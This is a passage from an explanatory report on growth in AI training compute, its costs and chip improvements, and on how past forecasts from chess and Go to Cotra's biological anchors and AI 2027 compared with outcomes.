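| Ten largest at any time, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 7.0 months | 3.3× |
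| Ten largest at any time, without them | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models at any time | 2020–2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0× |

The compute used to train OpenAI's models rose 50-million-fold in eight years, from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to New York Times figures cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). That is an average of about ninefold a year, but growth slowed over the period. Compute grew 17,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and only about 3,000-fold in the six years after that.

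In *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any time, and its 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year. Over six years, the low end of that interval would multiply compute by about 4,000 and the high end by about 47,000, compared with 8 for a doubling every two years.

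Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The largest model at that point should have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grew by a factor of 4 a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew by a factor of 5. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. This is a weak test, because the rates came from data that included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a factor between about 3 and 7, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

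### Cheaper computation and larger budgets

The cost of a training run depends on how much compute it uses and how much compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the performance bought by an average dollar spent on AI chips, after inflation, has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year, its cost must then grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year.

This is close to Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training costs, 3.5 times a year. Over three years, compute rises 125-fold, of which better price-performance accounts for a factor of 3.3 and higher spending for a factor of 38.

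Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so price-performance accounts for 25% of the growth and spending for 75%. Slower growth in price-performance would change this split only a little. At 1.41-fold a year, the rate of Moore's law, the share from cheaper computation would be 22%, and spending would have had to grow 3.5-fold a year. At 1.35-fold, the figure Epoch AI used in an analysis of how long training runs last, the share would be 19%. Price-performance also grew unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

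The same division gives very different results for earlier periods. Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.48-fold a year. If price-performance kept pace with Moore's law, budgets grew only about 5% a year. In OpenAI's sample from 2012 to 2017, compute grew 11.5-fold a year, and chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would explain just 14% of that growth.

Some of the remaining eightfold growth per year between 2012 and 2017 probably required no new spending. Epoch AI suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the computers available. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of the available GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large purpose-built clusters, which would explain why growth slowed around 2018. This explanation fits OpenAI's account, in which many results before 2014 came from a handful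 of GPUs, though Epoch AI is not confident in it. Even in 2018, OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs had cost less than $10 million to buy.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can use the extra money to train on more chips or to run the same chips for longer. They can also buy faster ones. For models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time, Epoch AI measured the growth of each factor separately:

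| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI found by measuring compute directly. The gap arises because different models lack different data. For models with all three figures, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left utilisation out. In a sample of only the five largest models, additional chips accounted for a larger share of the growth, 48%.

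The chips' speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, doubling every two years, but this figure doesn't measure price-performance. If a new chip is three times as fast as the old one and costs twice as much, performance per dollar rises by only half. A developer that replaces its chips one for one gets three times the compute but spends twice as much. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in speed per chip would attribute the whole gain to technology, even though much of it came from higher spending.

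AlexNet and GPT-4 show the same factors at work over a longer period, if the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right:

| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (2023) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500× |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.58 × 10¹² | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 197× |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 95 | 17× |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 33% | 33% | 1× |
| Training compute in FLOP | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 43 million× |

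On a logarithmic scale, additional chips supplied 54% of this increase, faster chips 30% and longer training 16%. Nvidia launched the older GPU in 2010 and the A100 in 2020, so chip speed grew about 1.7-fold a year. That is faster than Moore's law, partly because the A100's figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers and the older GPU's is for 32-bit numbers.

Longer training runs need no extra chips, but they still cost money, because the developer can't use the chips for anything else in the meantime. Since 2020, the training time of the five largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Training times can't keep growing indefinitely, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built with outdated chips and methods.

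### What has changed since 2025

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Until then, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI shifting effort from pre-training to post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by rewarding it for correct answers.

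Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Developers then began using new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The model later uses more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the savings.

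Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training a larger model takes longer to test and uses more compute for experiments, and suitable training problems take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for serving its users.

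GPT-5 was part of a wider pause in compute growth. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 56. Some companies did train much larger models, but these weren't clearly better than their rivals' smaller ones. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further growth would then require much more total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

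The prediction appears to have been right. The largest known training run had been that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By December 2026, Our World in Data ranked GPT-6 Astra, released that September, first at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI had estimated from GPT-4.5's test scores that its training used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make GPT-6 Astra's training about 15 times larger. That estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, Grok 4's cost per operation would imply 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making GPT-6 Astra's training only about five times larger.

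Models have grown larger again, but the record for training compute has not returned to fivefold annual growth. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest estimate only doubled in the next 19 months, while growth of 5 times a year would have raised it about 13-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's training compute rose about 45-fold in three and a half years, or 3 times a year. If each of these two estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6 times a year. The database may also be missing larger runs, since many of the newest models have no compute estimate. Still, the known runs suggest that the largest ones have grown more slowly since early 2025 than the trend since 2020.

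Spending on compute has not slowed in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4 times a year and OpenAI's about 3 times. This money pays for much more than each model's final training run, which is all that the usual figures for training compute include. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

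What counts as part of a training run has also become less clear. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Running models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also takes more and more compute. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this kind of use had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

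## How well have forecasts based on computing trends done?

Forecasters have predicted the supply of computing power much better than what people would achieve with it. Their predictions of achievements were most accurate in chess, where programs kept the same basic design for decades and forecasters could use the champion's rating as a fixed target, whereas in Go the design changed. For general AI, nobody knew how much compute would be enough, so even a perfect forecast of compute could not give a reliable date for its arrival.

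### Chess and Go

In November 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. This forecast, the best known of the early ones, did not use a computing trend. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

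Passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell extrapolated from existing programs and the speed of research, without estimating how fast a chess machine would have to be. They had a program that found proofs of theorems, and they knew of another that played a fair game of checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance who had read about their chess program and laughed at the forecast, knowing too much about chess to believe it.

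Deep Blue won 40 years after the 1957 talk, which had predicted a win within ten. A trend line would have given a better answer, but the data for one did not exist yet. Thompson and colleagues later fitted a line on which a program examining one position a second has a rating of 1,078. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, and at that pace they would have needed 46 years to climb from 1,078 to Kasparov's 2,815.

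In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The best programs then played like ordinary club players, and the average gain of 376 rating points per decade was too small to bring them to master level. Levy won the deciding match in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the leading program. The computer Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

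In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. Because he used ratings, he did not have to know how much of the rise came from hardware and how much from software. The Deep Blue team extrapolated speed instead, and its target of about 150 million positions a second was close to the 126 million that Deep Blue searched when it won. Both methods worked because programs still searched the tree of moves the way Shannon had described, strength kept rising with speed, and people and programs had ratings on the same scale.

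Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did it in 19 years. A century was still a reasonable estimate for the methods of 1997. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was about 3,300 points stronger than GnuGo, a program that used those older methods. At 74 points per doubling of compute, closing that gap would take about 45 doublings, or 90 years if compute doubles every two years.

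Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks made that calculation irrelevant. The new search method alone was worth about 1,000 points, as much as 13 or 14 doublings. There was some warning in 2013, when Crazy Stone, given a four-stone handicap, beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, as *Notch one more for computers* recounts.

Some people who trusted computing power came closer on the date but expected the wrong method. In *Forget chess*, a commentary on a 2002 article about Go, ChessBase thought a brute-force solution was far more likely to come first than a breakthrough in simulating human intuition, because chess had gone the same way. In 2007 Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted that the kind of intensive search Deep Blue used would produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo arrived within his deadline and used far more computation than Deep Blue,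 but it relied on learned judgment to avoid examining most moves.

### From the brain to a date

A chess forecaster could look up the champion's rating. Forecasters of general AI have no such target, so many have used the human brain as a substitute. They estimate how much compute a machine needs to match it, extrapolate how quickly compute becomes available, and read off the date when the two meet. If N is the amount needed, A the amount available today and g the factor by which it grows each year, the wait in years is

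t = ln(N / A) / ln g.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which projected strong AI for about 2010. In a 1998 paper he gave a later date and explained the estimate of N in detail:

1. The retina detects edges and motion in an image. A computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the same job.
2. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. If both compute equally well per gram, matching the brain takes roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
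3. Extrapolating past prices, computers costing about $1,000 would reach that speed in the 2020s.

The hardware forecast has held up well. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives Moravec's estimate as 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the total cost of owning that much capacity in 2024 at about $40,000. At that price, $1,000 buys 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to the estimate as Carey gives it and a quarter of Moravec's original figure.

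Moravec's calculation covers run-time compute but leaves out training. A machine with 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would need about 22,000 years to train GPT-4.

Kurzweil made similar forecasts with curves of calculations per second per $1,000, going back to mechanical calculators. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. The price forecast was too optimistic, since at Dean's 2024 figure $1,000 buys about 400 times less. If price-performance keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2039.

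Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 100, and other estimates differ far more. Carey cites estimates ranging from Moravec's 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for simulating the brain's chemistry. If compute doubles every two years, computers would reach the lowest estimate 77 years before the highest. A detailed simulation probably needs much more computation than the thinking it reproduces, so the highest estimates are a poor guide to what an AI needs. Even so, when compute grew only as fast as Moore's law, the choice of estimate could determine the forecast date almost by itself.

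### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is the most careful forecast of this kind. She estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI, one whose effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Because no single comparison with biology was convincing, she combined several, which she called anchors:

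- **A lifetime of learning.** The computation a human brain performs while growing up.
- **A network about as powerful as the brain.** How much training it needs depends partly on how long it must wait to learn whether an action worked. Cotra used separate anchors for waits of different lengths, from seconds to years.
- **Evolution.** The computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history that produced the human brain.

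Cotra weighted each anchor to get a probability distribution for N. She then forecast how fast spending would rise, compute would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount of compute needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Scott Alexander's retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to the predicted growth rate of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's report and a later version by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Physical compute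 contributed a factor of 3.6 and software a factor of 3, while Cotra had assumed that software would contribute only about 1.3.

Cotra's main evidence on software was a study of AlexNet's task, recognizing images. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not directly optimize a task that no one had yet solved. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander says later research found the opposite, with software progress much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easier ones like AlexNet's.

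The formula shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the goal as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². The forecast of 3.6 for effective compute implies about 2.8 for physical compute. With constant growth from 2020, the dates are:

| Growth rates used | Physical compute × software | Effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
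| As forecast | 2.8 × 1.3 | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Software corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 × 3.0 | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

These dates are simplified, since Cotra used a range of values for N and did not assume constant growth. But they agree fairly well with Crox's result, which came from putting the corrected rates into Davidson's model and moved its date from 2043 to 2030. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close.

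Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had made the related criticism that Cotra's forecast looked more certain than it was because she used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of software progress. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast when Alexander wrote. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist had argued that the report's conclusion mostly followed from its assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also pointed out how little evidence supported the figure for software, which turned out to matter more.

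### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Brains and AIs use computation differently, so in his view the amount one needs reveals almost nothing about the amount the other needs. An AI's needs depend on the method, and the best method is unknown until someone finds it. He opened the essay with Moravec's projection for 2010 as an example of a plausible calculation that had failed. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because researchers would probably find a better method before the 2050s.

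In the essay, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that the forecast can still serve as a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive, because if existing methods will work once enough compute is available, new methods can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answers that people who don't know how to build AI efficiently may also need more computation than a brain uses. Cotra's own estimate allowed for about ten trillion times the computation that earlier forecasters had estimated from a single brain, so the supposed bound had already moved a long way.

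Go shows that Yudkowsky's objection can be right. A forecaster in 1997 who extrapolated the existing kind of search would have been wrong by about 70 years. For general AI, Alexander argues that no comparable change has happened since 2020. Better models have come from larger data centers and from software gains that researchers can express as a multiple of compute. He considers reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, too small a change to count. Epoch AI credits their training methods with a tenfold saving in pre-training compute, but that brings the forecast date forward by only about a year when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

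Alexander also found that the choice of anchors mattered less than critics had feared. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a brain-sized network that has to plan hours or days ahead barely changes the forecast. Fast growth also reduces the uncertainty, since the range of brain estimates that spread forecasts over 77 years under Moore's law spreads them over only 11 at 10.7-fold growth a year.

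None of this shows that Cotra's N is correct. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that her dates were too late, but so far the main reason is faster progress with existing methods, not the new method he thought likely. His more basic claim, that the brain is a poor guide to N, will be easier to judge once people agree that transformative AI has arrived and can estimate how much compute it took.

### How long could OpenAI's trend last?

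Forecasts of compute itself are easier to check. In 2018 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional committee that he expected training compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months for five years, using existing hardware technology. That trend would have multiplied training compute by about 570,000 between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but the estimates for the two systems differ by a factor of only about 130.

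Carey had calculated that the money would run out first. He estimated that developing AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million in compute. A doubling time of about 3.5 months multiplies compute by ten roughly every year, while hardware took between 4 and 12 years to become ten times cheaper. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey took $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, as the most a company could spend, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, as the most the US government could:

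| Largest possible budget | Increase from $10 million | Time until the trend has to end |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company, $20 billion | 2,000× | 3.5–4.5 years |
| The US government, $200 billion | 20,000× | 5–6 years |
| The US government, with special chips that cut costs another 1,000-fold | 20 million× | 8–10 years |

Carey inverted one of the growth rates in the calculation, but correcting the error shortens the first two limits by only three to six months. He presented the limits as upper bounds, and they held. The trend broke long before anyone had to pay $20 billion for a training run. Even Grok 4, in 2025, cost only about $500 million to train.

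Carey also estimated when the trend, if it did continue, would reach the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates he used, that takes about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have passed that amount within 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in September 2026, more than eight years after Carey wrote. He had not predicted that this much compute would produce human-level AI, because an AI might learn less efficiently than a person. AlphaGo Zero needed about 300 years' worth of Go games to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and simulating a brain for that long would take 16 times as much compute as simulating it for 18 years.

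Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) that many people were wrong to take the fast growth in compute shown by OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI was near. The progress made since 2012 was already known, so if it had taken 300,000 times as much compute, each increase in compute had achieved less than people thought. Garfinkel also argued that such growth could not last. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, with disappointing results by then, unless something important changed. He noted that researchers in other fields usually treat rapidly rising costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend ever more on research without finding new drugs any faster.

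Garfinkel's argument is sound if people in 2018 could judge how far AI had come. They had good measures for Go and image recognition, but little idea of what larger language models would do. He was right that the growth of compute would slow, but too pessimistic about what the additional compute would achieve, partly because it went into a kind of model that had hardly featured in OpenAI's data. He accepted that if AI needs a certain amount of compute to match people, faster growth would make that happen sooner, even if the returns up to that point were poor. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

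### CSET's slowdown

In 2022, *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, again extended OpenAI's trend, this time until one training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States. With constant hardware prices, that would happen in June 2026. Doubling compute per dollar every two years would delay it by only 11 months, to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in the world's data centers for three years. A supply ten times larger would delay this by only a year.

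CSET correctly concluded that OpenAI's trend, in which compute grew 11.5 times a year, had to end soon and might already have started to slow, since GPT-3 and later models were below it. Compute for the largest language models later grew by an average of 5 times a year. Over five years, that growth multiplies compute by about 3,100, while OpenAI's trend would multiply it by 200,000.

The dates barely changed when CSET varied its assumptions about prices and chips, because at 11.5-fold annual growth even a tenfold error in the limit shifts them by less than a year. This made the conclusion look more secure than it was, since it applied only to that rate of growth. At 5-fold annual growth, with costs rising 3.5-fold a year, the same error shifts the date by almost two years, and a training run costing as much as US GDP is still far away.

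CSET also expected developers to depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialized applications than on "massive increases in compute usage". It advised governments to focus on training and attracting researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power. Developers did find better algorithms, but they used them alongside much larger budgets. Growth in compute slowed but was still fast enough to keep compute central to the industry.

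One of CSET's side calculations came close to the leaked figures for GPT-4. It estimated that a "GPT-4" with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 7,600 GPUs running for a year. The leaked figures for the real GPT-4 come to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the equivalent of 6,500 GPUs for a year. Some of this accuracy was luck. At six FLOP per parameter per token, CSET's model would have trained on only about 370 billion tokens, little more than GPT-3 did. Developers soon learned that smaller models trained on much more text make better use of the same compute.

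### AI 2027

Dean's compute forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI reaches superhuman ability by the end of 2027. Dean based the forecast on the supply of chips instead of extending the trend in training runs. He expected chips to become 1.35 times more efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so total computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Starting from 10 million H100-equivalents (each the capacity of one H100 chip) in March 2025, the total would reach about 18 million by the end of 2025 and, with a little extra progress in 2027, 100 million by the end of that year.

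Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, or 12 million if installation takes six months instead of three. Dean's forecast of 18 million fits well, but partly because two errors offset each other. Dean's figure for the end of 2024 was too high, at 8.5 million instead of about 6.7 million, and the forecast then had the stock roughly doubling in 2025, when it actually tripled.

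His forecast for the leading AI company shows the same pattern. He assumed that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and that the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives lower compute for 2024 and faster growth:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, Dean's forecast | 8.5 million | 18 million | 2.1× |
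| World stock, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.7 million | 20 million | 3× |
| OpenAI, at Dean's rate | 460,000 | 1.6 million | 3.4× |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's estimate | 386,000 | 1.7 million | 4.4× |

If the faster growth continues, Dean's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 will be too low. The world's capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, capacity would rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 52 million at the end of 2026. Dean forecast 40 million.

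The scenario was less accurate about the size of individual training runs. *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes the scenario as describing a leading public model in late 2025 that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The largest known run at that time, Grok 4's, was half as large, and GPT-6 Astra came close to 10²⁷ only in September 2026. The supply of chips can therefore match a forecast while the largest training run is smaller than predicted, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

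Predictions about what AI would be able to do were further off. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, found compute mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run, but progress across all its measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecast was 85% by mid-2025, and the self-assessment counted the best result as 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model with 80%, so the size of the miss depends on which score is used.

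The AI Futures Project did not simply average its 15 numerical predictions, because seven were about compute and would have made the scenario look more accurate. The group wrote that most of its uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive comes from not knowing what a given amount of compute will achieve.

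## Can chips keep improving?

AI chips will probably keep improving for many years, but some of their largest gains came from changes that engineers can make only once. Over the past decade, two design changes, circuits built for matrix multiplication and arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, contributed more than smaller transistors did. Manufacturers plan to keep packing transistors more tightly until at least 2038, though more slowly than before and at a higher cost.

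### Where the gains came from

In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained how his company had kept making its chips faster after Dennard scaling ended. By his count, the speed at which one Nvidia GPU could run neural networks rose about 1,000-fold between 2012 and 2022:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 40% |
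| Instructions that handle whole matrices | 12.5× | 37% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% |

This split understates the role of Moore's law, because smaller transistors made room for the new circuits. The 2022 chip, the H100, has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times as many as the 2012 chip. The last factor also overstates the usual gain, because it applies only when developers have set half of a network's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, which few do.

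An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches an instruction, collects two or three numbers, multiplies and adds them, and stores the result. By Dally's figures, fetching the instruction and collecting the numbers used about 20 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation itself. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small tables of numbers in response to a single instruction. This cut the overhead to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. The V100 had 38% more transistors than the P100 of the year before, but its peak 16-bit speed was six times as high.

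Shorter numbers save space because a multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, where doubling the digits in each number quadruples the single-digit products. They also use less memory and move around the chip faster. Neural networks tolerate the rounding fairly well, since each output is a sum of many terms whose errors partly cancel. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that AI chips were on average 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers in tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 13 times faster with 8-bit integers. Speed at a fixed 32 bits had doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

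Even when the number of bits used in each calculation is fixed, some of the progress comes from chip design. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year, and attributes this to both rising transistor counts and specialized design.

### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia announced the B200, the successor to the H100, in 2024. The memory figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the transistor counts come from Nvidia. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package can hold several dies.

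| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies in the package | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6× |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.3× |
| Peak speed, shortest floating-point format | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 9 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 4.5× |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 2.25× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4× |
| Power | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1.4× |

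A developer who moves from 16-bit numbers on an H100 to 4-bit numbers on a B200 gets about nine times the peak speed. Taking the number of dies, the transistors per die, the 16-bit speed per transistor and the shorter numbers in that order, the gain is

2 × 1.3 × 0.87 × 4 ≈ 9.

Manufacturing contributed little beyond the factor of 1.3, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes both chips, used two versions of the same basic process. The third factor is below 1, so the B200 does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor than the H100. Some of its additional transistors probably went into 4-bit circuits and the connection between the dies. Tensor cores don't explain any of the gain, since the H100 already had them.

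Nvidia built the B200 from two dies because it could not make a single die much larger. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100's die already covers 814. A second die doubles the package's speed but also roughly doubles the silicon the buyer pays for. At 16 bits, the B200's speed per watt is only 1.6 times the H100's.

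### What engineers can do again

Chipmakers have already made most of the gains available from shorter numbers. Nvidia went from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, the minimum. A 4-bit number can take just 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format stores an extra scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Training benefits less from shorter numbers because it often needs longer ones than running a finished model does.

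Tensor cores have little overhead left to remove. If the overhead uses a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic, eliminating it would save about 17% of the total. Designers could still gain by building chips for one kind of network, but such a chip might lose its value when researchers changed the network.

Companies can pay to repeat the other improvements by putting four dies in a package instead of two, stacking more memory beside them and shrinking the transistors again. More dies and memory make a package faster but don't necessarily make each operation cheaper.

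### What a dollar buys

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI adds up the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what the buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. It measures a chip's computing power as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip therefore scores no higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

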